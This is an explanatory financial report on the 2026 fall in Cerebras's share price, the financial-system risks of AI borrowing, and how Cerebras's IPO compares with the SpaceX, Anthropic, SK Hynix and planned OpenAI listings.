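A comparison with Nvidia, the largest chip company, suggests that much of Cerebras's fall was specific to Cerebras. From 19 August to 4 November, Cerebras's share price fell 57%, while Nvidia's market value fell about 9%. Even if Cerebras shares normally moved three times as much as Nvidia's, the sector would account for only about half of Cerebras's fall. Nvidia's fall from its October peak was larger, about 29% by 11 November, but still less than the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

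Investors were still buying other AI shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, and its shares fell below that price within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). Fortune later reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above the listing price. Two weeks of trading is a short record, but it does not suggest that investors were abandoning AI listings in general. If the whole sector was in a bubble, the fall in Cerebras shares was at most an early part of the bubble's collapse.

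Investors had some reason to expect the fall. Cramer and Smith both called the price too high on the first day, and the record of other IPOs, including the biggest first-day risers of 2025, supported their view. Jay Ritter's data, cited by the Miami Herald, show that newly listed companies have trailed comparable firms by an average of 3.6 percentage points a year over their first five years. For IPOs since 2010, the first-year gap has been about 9 points.

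This evidence made a fall from $311 likely, but gave no reason to expect one as large as 73%. It comes close to meeting Fama's standard for predicting falls in shares that jump on their first day, but not in AI shares in general. One correct warning about one company proves little unless someone also counts the warnings that turned out wrong.

The fall below $185 is harder to explain as the end of a first-day frenzy. By late November investors valued Cerebras at about half of what Smith had thought reasonable in May. Either that estimate was too generous, or investors later learned something about the size and safety of future orders. By November, at least, expected sales clearly mattered to buyers. When the shares jumped that month, 24/7 Wall St. noted that traders had looked past the quarter's loss to the raised sales forecast.

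### Shareholders' losses and the financial system

By the end of November, the share price had fallen from its first close to $99.56, cutting the value of the roughly 223 million shares that existed after the IPO by about $47 billion. Most of this was paper profit that early investors had held for a few months. Investors who bought the 34.5 million shares sold in the offering and kept them had lost about $2.9 billion.

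Losses like these threaten the financial system mainly when investors have borrowed money. An investor who pays $100 in cash for shares that fall 70% loses $70, and nobody else loses anything. An investor who puts in $40 and borrows $60 loses the whole $40, and if the shares are the only collateral, the lender loses another $30. If many borrowers fail at once, lenders may also lend less to sound businesses. The dot-com crash cost shareholders trillions of dollars but caused few bank failures, whereas the fall in US house prices before 2008 led to a banking crisis because banks had lent so much against houses.

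Cerebras itself had little debt for its size, and it held far more cash than it owed OpenAI. A lower share price did not reduce that cash, but it meant Cerebras would have to sell more new shares to raise the same amount. Raising $1 billion takes 5.4 million shares at $185 and 10 million at $100, so a company whose share price has fallen has more reason to borrow.

The rest of the industry was already borrowing heavily. In late November the Bank of England warned that debt for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, about 47 times what Cerebras raised in its IPO. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to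 spread. It also judged that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls, and depended on AI producing the profits investors expected.

Falling share prices alone could do wider damage because AI companies accounted for about 40% of the market's total value, according to Webull. A general fall would reduce many households' savings and probably their spending. Cerebras, worth less than $30 billion at the start of December, was far too small to cause that by itself.

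Cerebras's contracts show more clearly how trouble could spread. If OpenAI could no longer raise money and cut its orders, Cerebras would still owe rent on the data centers it had leased to fill those orders. Some of the landlords have probably borrowed to build the data centers, and their lenders would depend on a tenant that had just lost its largest customer.

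## The largest IPO of the year and the listings that followed

When Cerebras listed, its IPO was the largest in the United States so far in 2026, as Velazquez reported in *Cerebras Raises Billions in 2026’s Largest U.S. IPO* (2026). Several outlets also called it the largest US technology IPO since Uber's in 2019. Both rankings are by money raised. Cerebras held the 2026 record for four weeks, until SpaceX's IPO raised more than 13 times as much.

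### Largest by which measure?

An IPO's rank depends on which countries, industries and years the list covers, and on whether it counts the shares that underwriters buy under the over-allotment option.

| Company | Business | Date | Money raised | With over-allotment shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian | Electric vehicles | November 2021 | $11.9 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Uber | Ride-hailing | May 2019 | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion or more |
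| Medline | Medical supplies | December 2025 | $6.3 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Cerebras | AI chips | May 2026 | $5.55 billion | $6.38 billion |
| Arm | Chip designs | September 2023 | $4.9 billion | $5.2 billion |

Cerebras had the largest US IPO of 2026, but Medline had raised more in December 2025. Cerebras's total is larger only if the over-allotment shares are included for Cerebras and excluded for Medline.

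The comparison with Uber holds only if Rivian counts as a carmaker rather than a technology company, which is reasonable because Rivian makes its money by building and selling vehicles. Nolan and Goldman included Rivian and ranked Cerebras behind it and Uber among recent high-profile listings. The Next Web's *Cerebras just had the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* makes a different comparison. "Biggest since" normally refers to the last bigger deal, but the software company Snowflake raised less than Cerebras, $3.8 billion in 2020.

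Capital Brief called the offering the largest US semiconductor listing on record, ahead of Arm's $5.23 billion. Arm's figure includes over-allotment shares, so Cerebras was ahead with or without them. Arm is a British company that listed in New York, and its owner, SoftBank, sold all the shares in that offering and received the money.

The description of 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), a podcast interview with Feldman, calls the deal the largest semiconductor IPO in history, not just in the United States. That can be true only if an IPO has to be a company's first listing anywhere. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised more in Shanghai in 2020, about $6.6 billion, but its shares already traded in Hong Kong.

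### How the record fell

SpaceX began trading on 12 June 2026 after selling about 556 million shares at $135 each, for $75 billion. It also counts as an AI company because it had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in February. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

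| Company | First trade in 2026 | Money raised | First-day return | Later price, compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 14 May | $5.55 billion | +68% | −37% on 1 December |
| SpaceX | 12 June | $75 billion | +19% | About +10% on 19 November |
| Anthropic | 19 November | $81.3 billion | +17% | About +45% on 4 December |

The later figure for SpaceX compares its market value of about $1.95 trillion in November with $1.77 trillion at the offer price. By late July, the shares had fallen by about half from their peak in the week after the listing.

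Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on their first day, so investors who bought at the opening trade lost 13% by the close, similar to the 11% loss at Cerebras. SpaceX and Anthropic each left about $14 billion on the table, nearly four times as much as Cerebras, because their offerings were much larger, even though their shares rose by a smaller percentage.

Anthropic still holds the record for the largest IPO if over-allotment shares are counted. Its underwriters bought all 147 million of those shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), which brought Anthropic's total to about $93.5 billion. SpaceX's total was about $86 billion.

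Cerebras also lost its claim to the largest chip listing in the United States, on a loose definition. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chipmaker, raised $26.5 billion in July by selling depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares on a US exchange. ABC News ranks this as the third-largest IPO ever, just ahead of the oil company Saudi Aramco's $25.6 billion in 2019. But SK Hynix's shares had traded in Seoul for decades, so this was not its first public sale of shares. Aramco also raised more than SK Hynix if its over-allotment shares are included, for a total of $29.4 billion.

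### The bellwether claim

In May, commentators called Cerebras a bellwether, a company whose results investors treat as an early sign of how others will do. Some meant that its debut would show how much investors wanted AI shares. Others meant that a good debut would encourage more companies to list.

Nolan and Goldman called the offering a "stress test" for the AI listings that Wall Street expected later in the year. In *Cerebras IPO nearly doubles on Nasdaq debut*, Batycka named OpenAI and SpaceX as the companies to watch. Morningstar added Anthropic and predicted an "avalanche" of AI offerings.

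The claim that one listing would lead to others came mainly from investors and Axios. Rick Heitzmann, a partner at the venture capital firm FirstMark, said Cerebras would encourage people to "jump in, the water's warm", The Next Web reported. Axios thought Cerebras and two other new listings, the geothermal power company Fervo Energy and a Blackstone trust that invests in data centers, might help start the wave of IPOs that investors had awaited for years. It expected the wave to include smaller AI-related companies that had so far preferred to raise money privately.

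Some people doubted this at the time. Sam Lessin, a partner at Slow Ventures, said it was "very hard to care about anything other than the $3 trillion potential IPOs" of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web estimated that the three companies would seek more than $150 billion combined, and asked whether enough money would remain for anyone else.

### Which companies had already decided

Cerebras's debut on 14 May can't have caused decisions that companies made earlier. The table compares what the companies did with the plans that The Next Web and Batycka reported around the time of the debut.

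| Company | Reported plan in mid-May | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | List on 12 June and raise $50–75 billion at a value of $1.75 trillion | Listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion at a value of $1.77 trillion |
| Anthropic | List as early as October | Announced a confidential filing on 1 June and listed on 19 November |
| OpenAI | File in the second half of 2026 and list in the fourth quarter | Announced a confidential filing on 8 June and had not listed by early December |

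SpaceX's plans were too far along for Cerebras to have influenced its decision to go public. Musk had confirmed in December 2025 that the company would list, and by mid-May it had at least 21 banks working on the sale. Nasdaq had changed its rules in March so that very large newly listed companies could enter its main index sooner. SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May, six days after Cerebras's debut, but writing a prospectus and taking it through SEC review takes longer than that. SpaceX's valuation also hardly changed. At most, Cerebras's success made it easier for SpaceX to raise the top of its range.

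The Blackstone trust raised $1.75 billion in the same week as Cerebras (Garfinkle, 2026, *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO*), so it must also have planned its sale earlier. SK Hynix had said in December 2025 that it was considering a US listing.

Cerebras's debut is more likely to have influenced Anthropic and OpenAI, which both announced their filings within four weeks of it. OpenAI also filed earlier than Batycka had reported it would. But Anthropic was already discussing a listing with banks before it filed, and the paperwork takes months. OpenAI had a more obvious reason to hurry, because AP (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced its filing a week earlier. Dina noted in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026) that SpaceX was also about to list that week. Companies that need tens of billions of dollars from the same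 investors have reason not to list last.

### Did a wave of listings follow?

By early October, companies had raised $227.3 billion in 836 IPOs worldwide, the most since 2021, according to Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026). If that total includes SpaceX and SK Hynix at the amounts given above, they account for about 45% of it. Cerebras accounts for about 2%.

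Nasdaq, where Cerebras listed, had 46 IPOs in the third quarter, down from 76 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026). SK Hynix raised most of the money that operating companies raised in US IPOs that quarter. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said in October that companies in some sectors were rethinking when to list.

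Smaller AI companies were among those that waited. In September, Goswami (2026) reported in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* that the leading AI investments were holding up but that smaller deals further down the supply chain looked fragile. In December, Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore said that unlisted AI cloud companies had only postponed their IPOs, according to CFi.CN's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026). She expected them to look for other funding over the next few quarters if share prices stayed volatile.

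The skeptics in May were more accurate than Heitzmann, because the largest companies raised record sums while investors were less receptive to many smaller ones.

### Did Cerebras's fall deter anyone?

Axios warned in May that a large fall in Cerebras's shares could make individual investors hesitate to buy into the next big AI IPO. The shares did fall, but the timing suggests that this didn't deter other companies from going public.

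OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Cerebras was then still trading above its offer price. By the end of September, Nasdaq's slow quarter was over and several AI companies had postponed their IPOs. Cerebras shares at that point were only about 4% below the offer price, but 43% below their first close. The worst of the fall came in October.

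Some of the companies that delayed listing had little in common with Cerebras. *Wall Street’s IPO Market Loses Momentum as Investors Become More Selective* (2026), Ecorazzi's summary of a Financial Times report, gives the filling station operator EG Group as an example. It attributes the delays to caution about valuations and about how long the technology boom would last.

SpaceX was also more likely to deter individual investors. Grippi said they received 20% of the shares in its IPO, worth about $15 billion at the offer price. That is nearly three times the size of the whole Cerebras offering. Within weeks, SpaceX shares had fallen to half their peak.

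Anthropic went public at almost the worst moment for Cerebras, which closed 55% below its offer price on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut. Yet Anthropic had increased its offering from 825 million to 980 million shares and priced it above the $70–78 range, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Investors were also dealing with the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and with worries about an AI bubble. By then people had moved their hopes from Cerebras to Anthropic. A month before the listing, Chittum (2026), in *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?*, suggested that Anthropic might turn a weak market around.

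The fall in Cerebras's share price may still have discouraged a few smaller AI hardware makers from listing, because investors would compare them directly with Cerebras. No company has publicly given the fall as a reason for waiting.

### Cause, shared mood or coincidence

Cerebras's debut is unlikely to have had a large effect on other listings, partly because the sums involved were small. Investors who bought its shares at the offer price gained $3.78 billion on the first day, about 5% of what SpaceX raised a month later. The only visible change in another company's plans was OpenAI's early filing, which rivalry with Anthropic explains at least as well.

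The timing was partly coincidental, since each company had its own reasons to list. Cerebras had been trying to go public since 2024. Ortutay reported that Anthropic had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Anthropic's share of the proceeds from its IPO, about $79 billion before fees, would roughly cover the first year of that spending.

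Nicholas Smith of Renaissance Capital told Morningstar that Cerebras was "getting out while the going is good", before bigger names could overshadow it. If Smith was right, the expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI listings influenced when Cerebras went public, rather than the Cerebras IPO influencing their timing.

Investors' overall mood about AI shares is the explanation that best fits the evidence. They were eager for these shares well before 14 May, and Batycka noted that a large fund of chip shares had already gained 58% that year. The same demand could have raised Cerebras's offer price and helped SpaceX sell $75 billion of shares, without either company affecting the other. When investors became more selective in the autumn, Cerebras's shares fell and smaller companies postponed their IPOs, but there was still plenty of money for Anthropic.

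That makes Cerebras a bellwether in the weaker sense, and not a very reliable one. Its debut correctly suggested that investors would buy the largest AI offerings, but not that demand for smaller ones would fade within months. SpaceX's and Anthropic's first-day gains add little support for calling Cerebras a bellwether, because both were close to the 19% average for all US IPOs since 1980.

### OpenAI's plans in December 2026

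Of the three large companies that commentators named in May, only OpenAI has not listed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an IPO in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and the company looked for private funding instead. Dina reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) that investors were offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion in September, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion.

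OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report of 1 December. The company has also reduced its private funding round after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

| | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money sought | $30 billion | Up to $20 billion |
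| Target valuation | At least $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Expected listing | Not in 2026 | First half of 2027 |

About $11 billion of the money had arrived by early November. OpenAI could spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, $11 billion would last about three months. OpenAI also has money from earlier rounds, including a March round in which investors committed $122 billion. It forecasts that its revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

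The lower target is still almost 50% above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, so investors have not turned against the company. But the delay matters more to Cerebras than any other listing does, because OpenAI accounts for about four-fifths of Cerebras's signed orders. An IPO in 2027 would give OpenAI another way to pay for those orders. It would also require OpenAI to publish audited accounts, which Cerebras's shareholders could use to judge how well OpenAI can afford them.
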